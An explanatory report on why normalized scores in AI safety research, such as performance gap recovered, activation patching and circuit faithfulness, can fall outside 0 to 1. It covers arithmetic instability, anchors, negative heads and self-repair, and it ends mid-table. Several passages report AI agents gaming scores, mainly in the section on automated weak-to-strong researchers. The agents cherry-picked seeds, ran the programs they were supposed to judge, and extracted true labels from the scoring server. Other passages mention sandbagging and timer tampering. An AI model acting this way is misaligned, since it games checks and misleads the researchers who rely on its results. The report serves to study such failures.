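# Scores outside their nominal range in AI safety measurements

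## What is a score's nominal range, and how can a score leave it?

Researchers in AI safety often report results on a scale where 0 stands for no effect and 1, or 100%, for the whole effect or perfect performance, but some published results don't fit that scale. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, isolated a small part of a language model that scored 3.48 for faithfulness, where 1 would mean that the part matches the whole model on the measured behaviour. AI agents asked to speed up a program have submitted code that appears to run in almost no time. Some models have done worse on multiple-choice questions than they would have by guessing at random. Such a score may be a mistake or may reflect something real in the model, and the first step in finding out which is to check how the researchers built the scale.

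### The formula and its anchors

A raw measurement means little on its own. Fifty correct answers out of 100 are a good result if earlier methods gave 20 and a poor one if they gave 60. Researchers therefore take two reference measurements, the anchors, and assign them the values 0 and 1. Every other result then gets its place from one formula:

normalized score = (raw score − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor)

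In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. Suppose the weak model answers 20 of 100 test questions correctly, and the strong model answers 70 correctly after training on the true labels. These two results are the lower and upper anchors. If the strong model answers 50 correctly after training on the weak model's labels, it has closed (50 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.6 of the gap. Researchers call this score the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the strong model instead answers 90 correctly, its PGR is 70 / 50 = 1.4, an overshoot. If it answers only 5 correctly, its PGR is −15 / 50 = −0.3, a negative recovery, which means it did worse than its supervisor.

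The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. The upper anchor of 70 is what one model reached in one training run, so another model, or the same one with different data, may exceed it.

### Nominal and hard bounds

The score's nominal range, where people expect it to fall, is 0 to 1. A hard bound is a limit that follows from the definition of the measurement. In the example, the raw score has hard bounds because no model can answer fewer than 0 or more than 100 of the 100 questions correctly. The formula converts these bounds to PGRs of −0.4 and 1.6. A PGR of 1.4 from this experiment would be surprising but possible, while 1.7 would have to be an error.

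Chance accuracy is also only a nominal lower bound. Blind guessing on questions with four options gets 25% right on average, but a model can score as low as 0%.

Hard bounds cause the reverse problem, saturation, in which scores are so close to the end of the scale that they no longer distinguish the things measured. If two models both answer all 100 questions on a test correctly, they get the same score, even if one would fail slightly harder questions and the other would not. Saturation is harder to notice than an out-of-range score because a saturated score looks normal, even though it leaves out any differences beyond the limit.

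### Logits and activation patching

Several of the strangest scores come from interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3 means the model gives the right answer about 20 times the probability of the wrong one. The logit difference has no fixed upper or lower limit.

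Activation patching uses this measure to find out which parts of a model cause an answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations, the internal values that it computes along the way.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome" instead of "Paris".
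3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activations of one component with those from the clean run.

If the patched run moves the model back towards "Paris", the component matters for the answer. The corrupted run is scored as 0 and the clean run as 1. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patched run with a difference of 1 then scores 0.6, and one with a difference of 5 scores 1.4.

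Zhang and Nanda write that this normalized score "typically lies in [0,1]". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, likewise expect the patched output to lie "typically somewhere between" the outputs of the two unpatched runs. "Typically" leaves room for exceptions, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses a very similar definition, explicitly notes that scores outside the interval are possible. The patched run is a third state, in which one component's activation comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt while the rest of the model runs on the Colosseum prompt, so its output need not lie between the other two. The expectation that it will comes from treating the patched run as a blend of the unpatched ones.

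Patching the same component can also give different results depending on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda call the procedure above denoising. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for what breaks. If an answer requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, while corrupting A alone in a clean run destroys the answer.

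Researchers could replace the logit difference with the probability of the right answer, which always lies between 0 and 1, but probability can miss components that the logit difference detects. Zhang and Nanda observed this on a standard test task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, contains two attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping a name and patched the heads one at a time. They detected both of these heads with the logit difference, but only one with probability. This is probably because probability can't fall below zero. If the corrupted prompt already leaves "Mary" with very little probability,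 a head that makes "Mary" less likely can hardly lower it further.

### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value from another input. The last method is called resample ablation or activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averages and resampled values delete only the information that varies between inputs. Replacing the output with zeros also deletes the information that stays constant.

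A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. To test one, they usually ablate everything outside it and check how closely the remainder reproduces the full model. That closeness is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it with the formula from above:

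faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with all components ablated. A circuit that scores 0 recovers nothing, and one that scores 1 has the same logit difference as the full model.

Other researchers use the same word for a different scale. Miller and colleagues discuss a well-known circuit for the "John and Mary" task, which recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in its discoverers' own test. That percentage is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no lower anchor. A score of 0% therefore means that the circuit gives both names equal logits, and a negative score means that it gives the wrong name the higher logit. Under the MIB formula, a negative score means instead that the circuit does worse than a model with everything ablated. The choice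 of anchor can also depend on the research question. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) aims to explain the effect of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, so it sets the unsteered model at 0 and the steered model at 1.

*A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve small logic problems, shows how much this matters. It reports a circuit of 13 attention heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B whose logit difference is 0.94 of the full model's. This scale again has no lower anchor. The empty circuit scores −1.0 because it favours the wrong answer as strongly as the full model favours the right one. Removing one family of heads from the circuit gives −1.11, which looks like an extreme failure, and removing another gives 0.17, which looks like an almost complete one. If the empty circuit is set to 0 and the full model stays at 1, −1.11 becomes about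 −0.06, barely worse than having no circuit, and 0.17 becomes about 0.59, more than halfway to the full model. The researchers had also expected the complete circuit to approach or surpass the full model, so they did not regard 1 as a ceiling.

Whether a score above 1 counts as a success depends on what the researcher wants from a circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two metrics, both computed over circuits of many sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits score 0.6 at half of the sizes and 1.4 at the other half, the CPR is 1.0, which could pass for a perfect match, but the CMD is 0.4. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on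 a competition that used both metrics, suggests that CPR suits the search for components that help a model do well, and that CMD is more useful for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour.

Neither metric has a known best or worst value in a realistic network. Mueller and colleagues conclude that they cannot bound the scores without losing information, and their CPR results reach 3.20. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measures how much removing a circuit damages a task, on a scale where 1 is the damage from patching every candidate component. Before subtracting the harm to other tasks, the paper caps the damage to the target task at 1, so that a circuit gets no extra credit for exceeding 1. It leaves faithfulness itself uncapped and calls values above 1 "overshoot".

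### Agent benchmarks and reward models

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent benchmark is a set of such tasks and a procedure, often a program, for scoring the outcome. If the score is the share of tasks completed, it must fall between 0 and 100%. If the score is based on a measured quantity, its bounds depend on how the designers express that quantity. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at the start and a human expert cuts that to 40. If 100 seconds scores 0 and 40 seconds scores 1, an agent that reaches 64 seconds scores 0.6, and no agent can score above 1.67 because running time can't be negative. If the designers report the speed-up factor instead, the score has no upper bound, and a running time of 0.01 seconds counts as a 10,000-fold improvement.

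Reward models usually have neither anchors nor hard bounds. Developers train a reward model on preferences between outputs, often people's choices between two answers to the same question. The model then gives any output a single number, which is used to train another model. Pairwise choices only indicate how far apart two outputs' scores should be, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward can therefore be "unusually high" only relative to the rewards of other outputs, and the nominal range is the range that ordinary outputs cover.

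### Five candidate explanations

The arithmetic may be unstable because the formula divides by the distance between the anchors. When that distance is small, a minor error in the raw measurement changes the normalized score a lot. With anchors 0.1 apart, an error of 0.2 moves the score by 2.

An anchor may also be badly chosen. If the strong model in the PGR example had trained poorly on the true labels and reached 40 instead of 70, the result of 50 would score 1.5 instead of 0.6, with no change in the model under study.

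In interpretability experiments, the intervention itself may cause an out-of-range score, because it can push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Miller and colleagues concluded that published faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' choice of method as well as the circuit's components.

The score may also be correct and describe a real mechanism. A circuit that leaves out the negative components of a model may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A model that scores below chance may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) by recognizing the right answers and avoiding them.

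Finally, the agent or model may have exploited the scorer. For example, an agent that tampers with the timer instead of speeding up the program gets an excellent time in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same score. For instance, a negative component can produce a modest overshoot, which a small distance between the anchors then inflates. But a researcher who looks more closely should expect to find different things depending on which explanations apply.

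| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Unstable arithmetic | The extreme scores come from cases where the anchors nearly coincide, and the raw values look ordinary |
| Badly chosen anchor | The score returns to the nominal range when another reasonable reference replaces the anchor |
| Artefact of the intervention | The score changes sharply with the type of ablation, although the circuit stays the same |
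| Real mechanism in the model | Removing or restoring a specific component shifts the score as predicted, on new inputs and under several types of intervention |
| Exploitation of the scorer | The agent's code or the model's output contains a shortcut, and a stricter check of the same task removes the gain |

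## When is an out-of-range score a product of the arithmetic?

Unstable arithmetic is the easiest of these explanations to check because it requires only the raw measurements behind a score, with no new experiment. The arithmetic becomes unstable when the anchors are close together. With anchors at 20 and 70, a raw result of 75 scores 1.1. With anchors at 69 and 70, the same result scores 6, and a raw result of 64 scores −5.

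The measured distance between the anchors has its own error. If the true anchors are 69 and 70 and each measurement can be off by a point, the measured distance can be anything from −1 to 3. A negative distance reverses the score's sign, so an improvement looks like a decline.

### Ratios of averages and averages of ratios

A published score usually summarizes many prompts. Researchers can average the raw values over all prompts and then divide, or they can compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose they test a circuit on two prompts and score it as its logit difference divided by the full model's:

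| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 2.05 | 2 | 5.4 |

Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.05, or about 0.98, but averaging the two ratios gives about 5.4. The results differ because averaging the ratios counts both prompts equally, while dividing the averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 2 has a weight of only about 2%.

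The ratio of averages is much steadier. If the full model had leaned slightly towards the wrong name on prompt 2, with a logit difference of −0.1 instead of 0.1, the average of ratios would drop from 5.4 to −4.6, while the ratio of averages would move only from 0.98 to 1.03. But the ratio of averages lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Its value of 0.98 looks like a near-perfect match, although the circuit is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.9 too high on the second.

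### The spread behind the 87% circuit

The 87% that Kevin Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small is a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues re-examined the circuit, averaged the ratios for individual prompts instead, and got substantially higher percentages. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

An ordinary circuit can score 20,000% if the full model's logit difference is close to zero. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 3 gets that score when the full model's is 0.015, meaning the full model gives the two names almost equal probability. But small denominators can't explain the whole spread. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, a range that a few extreme values hardly affect. Even though the circuit matches the model on average, it differs from the model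 on many individual prompts.

Researchers disagree about which ratio is right. Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural. A reviewer of the original paper had raised the same issue, and Wang's team replied that averaging is linear, so the average difference in logits equals the difference in average logits. That is true, but the metric also involves division, and averaging before dividing can give a different result from averaging after, as the two-prompt example shows. Still, the average of ratios is a poor replacement, because a few prompts on which the model's logit difference is near zero can determine it.

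Miller and colleagues' better argument is that a good explanation of a behaviour should fit with low variance across prompts. Otherwise the circuit's average may come partly from scores far above 100% and below 0% cancelling out. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average, which makes the choice between the two ratios less important.

Even the steadier ratio depends on the order of the names in the prompts. Some prompts name the right answer second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is Mary. Others name it first. The circuit scored consistently higher when the right answer came second, so a different mix of prompts would have changed the headline figure.

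The score also depends on how many prompts are averaged for the ablation. Wang's team replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards certain wrong answers, while a larger average only removes information.

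### Performance gap recovered

In weak-to-strong research, the score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), and its denominator is the gap between two trained models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PGR in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. A large model, which they call the student, learns from the small model's labels. The upper anchor is the same large model's accuracy after training on true labels, which they call the "strong ceiling".

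On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training on weak labels gave a median PGR of about 25%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions raised the median to nearly 80%. For reward models, PGR was usually around 10%. One task with a tiny gap between the anchors can dominate a mean but hardly moves a median.

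Burns and colleagues expected the student to land "typically" between its supervisor and the ceiling. Outside that range, the meaning of a PGR depends on the order of the anchors:

| Order of the anchors | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling above weak model | Above the ceiling | Above 1 |
| Ceiling above weak model | Below the weak model | Below 0 |
| Ceiling equal to weak model | Any | Undefined |
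| Ceiling below weak model | Above the weak model | Below 0, although the student did best |
| Ceiling below weak model | Below the ceiling | Above 1, although the student did worst |

The last two rows describe real experiments. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used the language model Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The supervisor scored 89.4%, and the supposed ceiling was only 89.1%. A student trained on all the weak labels scored 86.6%, and one trained only on labels the supervisor seemed certain about scored 90.0%. The formula would give the worse student a PGR of about 9.3 and the better one −2. Guo and Yang say the metric is invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling, and they print a dash instead of a number.

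### Negative recovery

Even when the anchors are in the right order, the size of a negative PGR is a bad guide to how much worse the student did than its supervisor. The four students below come from three studies. Guo and Yang ran the experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report the result on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The result on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, is from Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*

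| Test | Weak | Ceiling | Student | Student − weak (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.6% | 12.6% | 9.2% | −2.4 | −2.43 |
| ETHICS | 79.0% | 86.5% | 60.5% | −18.5 | −2.44 |
| BoolQ | 64.9% | 89.9% | 61.0% | −3.9 | −0.16 |
| MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 22.6% | −1.2 | −0.13 |

The first two PGRs are almost identical, but the student on ETHICS lost nearly eight times as many points. The student on BoolQ lost more points than the one on GSM8K, yet its PGR is about 15 times closer to zero. The GSM8K figure comes mostly from the one-point gap between its anchors.

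Negative PGRs with a wide gap deserve more attention, because the arithmetic can't have created them. The gap on BoolQ is 25 points. Lang and colleagues tried six existing training methods there with GPT-2, a small and old model, as supervisor, and three left the student worse than GPT-2. With a better supervisor, which was 78.9% accurate, all six gave PGRs between 18% and 40%. This suggests GPT-2's labels were too poor for those three methods to use.

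Shi and colleagues found another such case when they compared students that learned from step-by-step solutions with students that learned from bare answers. The students given bare answers scored below their supervisors on both maths tests. Shi and colleagues suggest that a student can check a written solution for mistakes, but learns only the error from a wrong answer without its reasoning.

### The ceiling is one training run

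A better training procedure would raise the strong ceiling, even though Burns and colleagues describe it, intuitively, as "everything the strong model knows". In their experiments, stopping a student's training at the best moment, as judged by true labels, raised performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks by 15 percentage points over the end of training. The ceiling model's performance could vary with its training procedure in the same way.

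A method that would also help the ceiling model can produce an overshoot because researchers didn't apply it to that model. In Burns and colleagues' reward-model experiments, the best method began with additional training on unlabelled text from the task. They avoided this problem by giving the ceiling model the same training.

Shi and colleagues report several PGRs above 100%. They keep only those training questions on which the weak model answers consistently, train the strong model on them, and let the improved model answer the discarded questions for a second round. The ceiling model learns from the reference answers instead. Their best results after two rounds were:

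| Models and test | Weak | Ceiling | Gap (points) | Best student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 5.6 | 81.5% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 8.2 | 21.8% | 127% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 9.4 | 35.2% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 27.3 | 72.9% | 90% |

The three overshoots occurred where the gap was below ten points. A small gap leaves the student less to recover and magnifies any lead over the ceiling model, but it can't put the student ahead by itself. On MATH, the student scored 127% by answering 109 of 500 questions correctly, against 98 for the ceiling model. Each extra correct answer added 2.4 percentage points to the PGR.

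Shi and colleagues worried about this and repeated the DeepSeek comparison on 5,000 MATH questions. The weak model's accuracy fell from 11.4% to 9.34% and the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.12%, which widened the gap by almost a third, from 8.2 to 10.78 points. The best student's lead over the weak model also grew, from 10.4 to 11.56 points, but its PGR fell from 127% to 107%. Of the 13 students tested on both sets, seven exceeded 100% on the small set and only three on the large one.

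The main change on the larger test was that the best student's lead over the ceiling model shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs to the weak model's lower accuracy on that test, but this explains little. If the weak model had stayed at 11.4%, the best student's PGR would have been 109% instead of 107%, and for students below the ceiling, lower weak-model accuracy raises PGR. Shi and colleagues also conclude that 500 questions are a reliable substitute for 5,000. That is fair for broad comparisons between good and bad settings, since the same two students came top on both sets, but not for the claim that a student beat its ceiling.

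### Measures with a different reference

Some researchers avoid the ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) gives the PGR formula but reports test accuracy instead, as the more detailed measure. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, subtracts the student's accuracy from the ceiling's and reports the difference in percentage points. With its proposed method, students beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points when the training and test data came from the same source, which is easy to recognize as a tie. As a PGR, the same lead would be 1.01 if the anchors were 10 points apart and 1.55 if they were 0.2 points apart.

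The difference is also easy to break down. On data from a new source, those students scored 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels from that source. Models trained on true labels from the old source fell short by an average of 5.22 points across the evaluations on new sources. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the change of data and would remain with perfect supervision.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, keep PGR but add a ratio with a different reference. They work with excess risk, the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the true values without noise, so lower is better. Their outperforming ratio (OPR) is:

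OPR = excess risk of the strong baseline / excess risk of the student

The strong baseline is the large model trained on the small set of true labels that the weak supervisor learned from. An OPR below 1 means that a developer would do better to skip the weak supervisor and train the large model on those labels. PGR can't be used to detect this. In one simulation, the student beat its supervisor, which makes PGR positive, but did worse than the strong baseline.

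OPR can't be negative, and it stays stable when the weak model and the ceiling are close together, because neither appears in it. But it can become unstable if the student's error approaches zero, because its denominator then becomes small. Both ratios can also fall while the student improves. In the analysis by Dong and colleagues, more true labels reduce the part of the student's error that comes from noisy labels, but they also improve the models the student is compared with, so a falling ratio may mean only that those models improved faster.

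### PGR as a target for automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for weak-to-strong training methods that would maximize PGR. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, reaching a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 combined hours of work at a cost of about $18,000.

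A small denominator probably doesn't explain that result, since Wen and colleagues chose two models with a substantial gap between them. It was unclear whether the methods would work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, two datasets the agents had not used to develop it. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but left the student worse than its supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much weaker on code. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained 0.5 points, within the noise.

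The agents also gamed the score in several ways:

- Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.
- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs that they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
- Agents extracted true labels from the scoring server. Once the anchors are fixed, every additional correct answer raises PGR by the same amount. An agent could submit its predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score revealed the right label.

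Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic states that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. None of the tricks has to push PGR above 1. A student with stolen labels can score a plausible 0.9, which a check for out-of-range values alone would miss.

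In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. They changed the scale, setting the untrained model's score at 0 and a perfect benchmark score at 1. This "closed fraction" can't exceed 1 because no model can score above perfect. It is negative if training made the model worse, and it becomes unstable if the untrained model is already close to perfect.

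The agents maximized the geometric mean of the closed fractions on three to five benchmarks, so the overall score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method can therefore score zero despite large gains on the other benchmarks. This affects the comparison with 28 human researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours but could not revise them. Only four of the seven behaviours had a human idea that scored above zero and also preserved the model's general abilities.

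Agents could still gain points from noise. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating. One common form of cheating was to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Noise also inflates results without cheating, because the reported agent result for each behaviour is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the maximum of many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

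### Uncertainty and raw anchors

An interval for a normalized score must account for uncertainty in both anchors. Fieller's method, a standard way to compute such an interval, tests every possible value r of the ratio. For PGR, it keeps r if the student's lead over the weak model, minus r times the gap between the anchors, is within sampling error of zero.

For Shi and colleagues' best student on 500 MATH questions, this gives a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 2.55 around the reported 1.27. On 5,000 questions, the interval is about 0.93 to 1.24 around 1.07. Both intervals contain 1, so neither test shows that the student beat the ceiling. Each interval extends further above the estimate than below it because narrowing the gap slightly raises the ratio more than widening it by the same amount lowers it.

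These intervals treat the errors of the three accuracies as independent. They are probably somewhat too wide, because all three models answered the same questions and probably failed on many of the same hard ones. Researchers who have per-question results can account for this with a bootstrap, in which they draw questions at random with replacement, recompute all three accuracies and the PGR, and repeat this thousands of times.

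If the gap between the anchors isn't clearly different from zero, Fieller's method gives no finite interval. Guo and Yang's PGR of −2.43 on GSM8K is probably such a case. Even on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, the one-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so the data would be consistent with a ceiling either below or above the weak model's score.

Intervals of this kind reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. They leave out random variation between training runs, which researchers can measure by training the student and both reference models several times. Dong and colleagues, for example, ran their simulations 40 times. The intervals also leave out the effect of selecting the best result. The student with a PGR of 127% came from the best of 20 settings that Shi and colleagues tried on the same 500 questions.

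The simplest safeguard is to print the weak, student and ceiling accuracies next to every PGR, along with the number of test questions. Readers can then see how small the gap is, compute an interval and check the division. For example, in their experiment with bare answers, Shi and colleagues report a PGR of −31.8% on MATH, but the accuracies they list (14.6% weak, 11.4% student and 30.93% ceiling) give −19.6%. A 500-question test can't produce 30.93% either, since its accuracies come in steps of 0.2 points. The same weak and ceiling figures appear in the paper's GSM8K results, so someone probably copied them into the wrong place.

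## How can part of a model outperform the whole?

A circuit can score above 1 even when the anchors are far apart and the arithmetic is correct. One reason is that the circuit leaves out negative components, which are parts of the full model that push against the answer the researcher is measuring.

Suppose only two components affect a model's logit difference. One adds 5 and the other subtracts 2, so the full model has a logit difference of 3. With both components ablated, the difference is 0.

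| Components kept | Logit difference | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 5 | 1.67 |
| Second only | −2 | −0.67 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

The components' separate scores add up to 1, so one component can score above 1 only if the others together score below 0.

Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) checked this on Qwen3-4B, using prompts in which the answer is one of two arbitrary labels. The components' contributions added up to within 0.05, on average, of the model's own logit difference, which was 0.68. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, those in the nine layers before them contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs (layers that process each position in the text separately) contributed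 −0.11.

Such a breakdown describes a single run, though. Removing a component changes the input to later components, so they may no longer add what they added before.

### Negative heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known negative components are two attention heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which introduced the circuit for the "John and Mary" task. Using path patching, the researchers took one head at a time and replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They froze the other heads so that the change could not affect them.

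Patching any of three heads sharply lowered the logit difference. These "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Patching either of two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number, counted from zero), raised it. These heads also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

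A circuit without negative heads doesn't necessarily overshoot the full model's score. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that lacked both the negative heads and a group of backup heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while their main circuit, which includes both groups, was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit may match the full model because the effects of its omissions partly cancel out. It did worse on a stricter test that removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model. The full model kept much more of its performance, so the circuit was missing heads that could compensate for the removed ones.

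### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They found that its main role has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

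To find where the head matters, the researchers replaced its output with its average and looked at the 5% of predictions that this affected most. In a sample of these, 80% fitted the three steps. The head's weights are also consistent with those steps. For 85% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most.

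They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and scored the result with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A score of 0 means the predictions are as far from the original model's as when the head's direct output is replaced by its average, and 1 means they are identical to the original model's. Copy suppression alone scored 0.769. KL divergence can't be negative, so this score can't exceed 1 and could never show an overshoot.

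These results change what the head's negative sign means. In the "John and Mary" task, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so suppressing copying gives the head a negative score. On web text, the same suppression improves the model's predictions on average. A circuit without the head may therefore do better on the chosen task, although the model as a whole would be worse without it.

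McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. Besides reducing overconfidence, the heads might correct crude copying by earlier layers. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, and the heads might offset a side effect of this. That can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in models with separate matrices.

### Self-repair

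To make sure they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Some of these were backup heads that had contributed little before. The negative heads also counted less against "Mary" than before, and 10.7 began to count in its favour.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose when they ablated the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise, because there was less copying for them to suppress. Backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they attend to it more when the name movers are missing.

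To include this kind of reaction in the two-component example, suppose the second component subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, instead of always subtracting 2. The full logit difference is still 3, but removing the first component now lowers it to 0 instead of −2, so the measured loss is 3 instead of 5. The second component on its own scores 0 instead of −0.67, because it has nothing to suppress.

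Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. It also found that late MLPs tend to push down the model's most likely token, much as the late MLPs in Qwen3-4B pushed against the right label.

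Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from the Hydra study that later components compensate for about 70% of the contribution lost when a component is ablated, so a researcher sees only about 30% of it.

Compensation by later components can reverse a ranking. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the name movers had an effect of 0.14, while their backups had an effect of 0.74. They then held various later components at their original values during the patch, so that those components couldn't compensate. The name movers' effect averaged 1.16 and the backups' averaged 0.60 across many choices of which components to hold.

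Both rankings can be useful. The first better reflects what would happen if a developer deleted the heads, since self-repair would occur then too. The second is a better guide to which heads contribute most in normal use.

Negative heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, head 11.10 has more copying to suppress, so ablating only one of them understates their combined effect. A faithfulness test limits this compensation because the researcher ablates every head outside the circuit, including any backups. A head can therefore seem dispensable in the full model but essential in a circuit.

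### The garden-path circuits

The faithfulness score of 3.48 from the start of this report comes from a study of garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one interpretation and then turn out to have another. Hanna and Mueller used two main types:

- In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill seems to be what the politician signed, and a comma can follow. But the sentence could also continue with "was", as in "After the politician signed, the bill was…" without its comma.
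- In "The guitarist knew the song", the sentence could end there or continue with "was too long".

They broke down the activations of two models into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a small number of active, often interpretable units. Then they built circuits from the features with the largest estimated effects on the choice between the two continuations.

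| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
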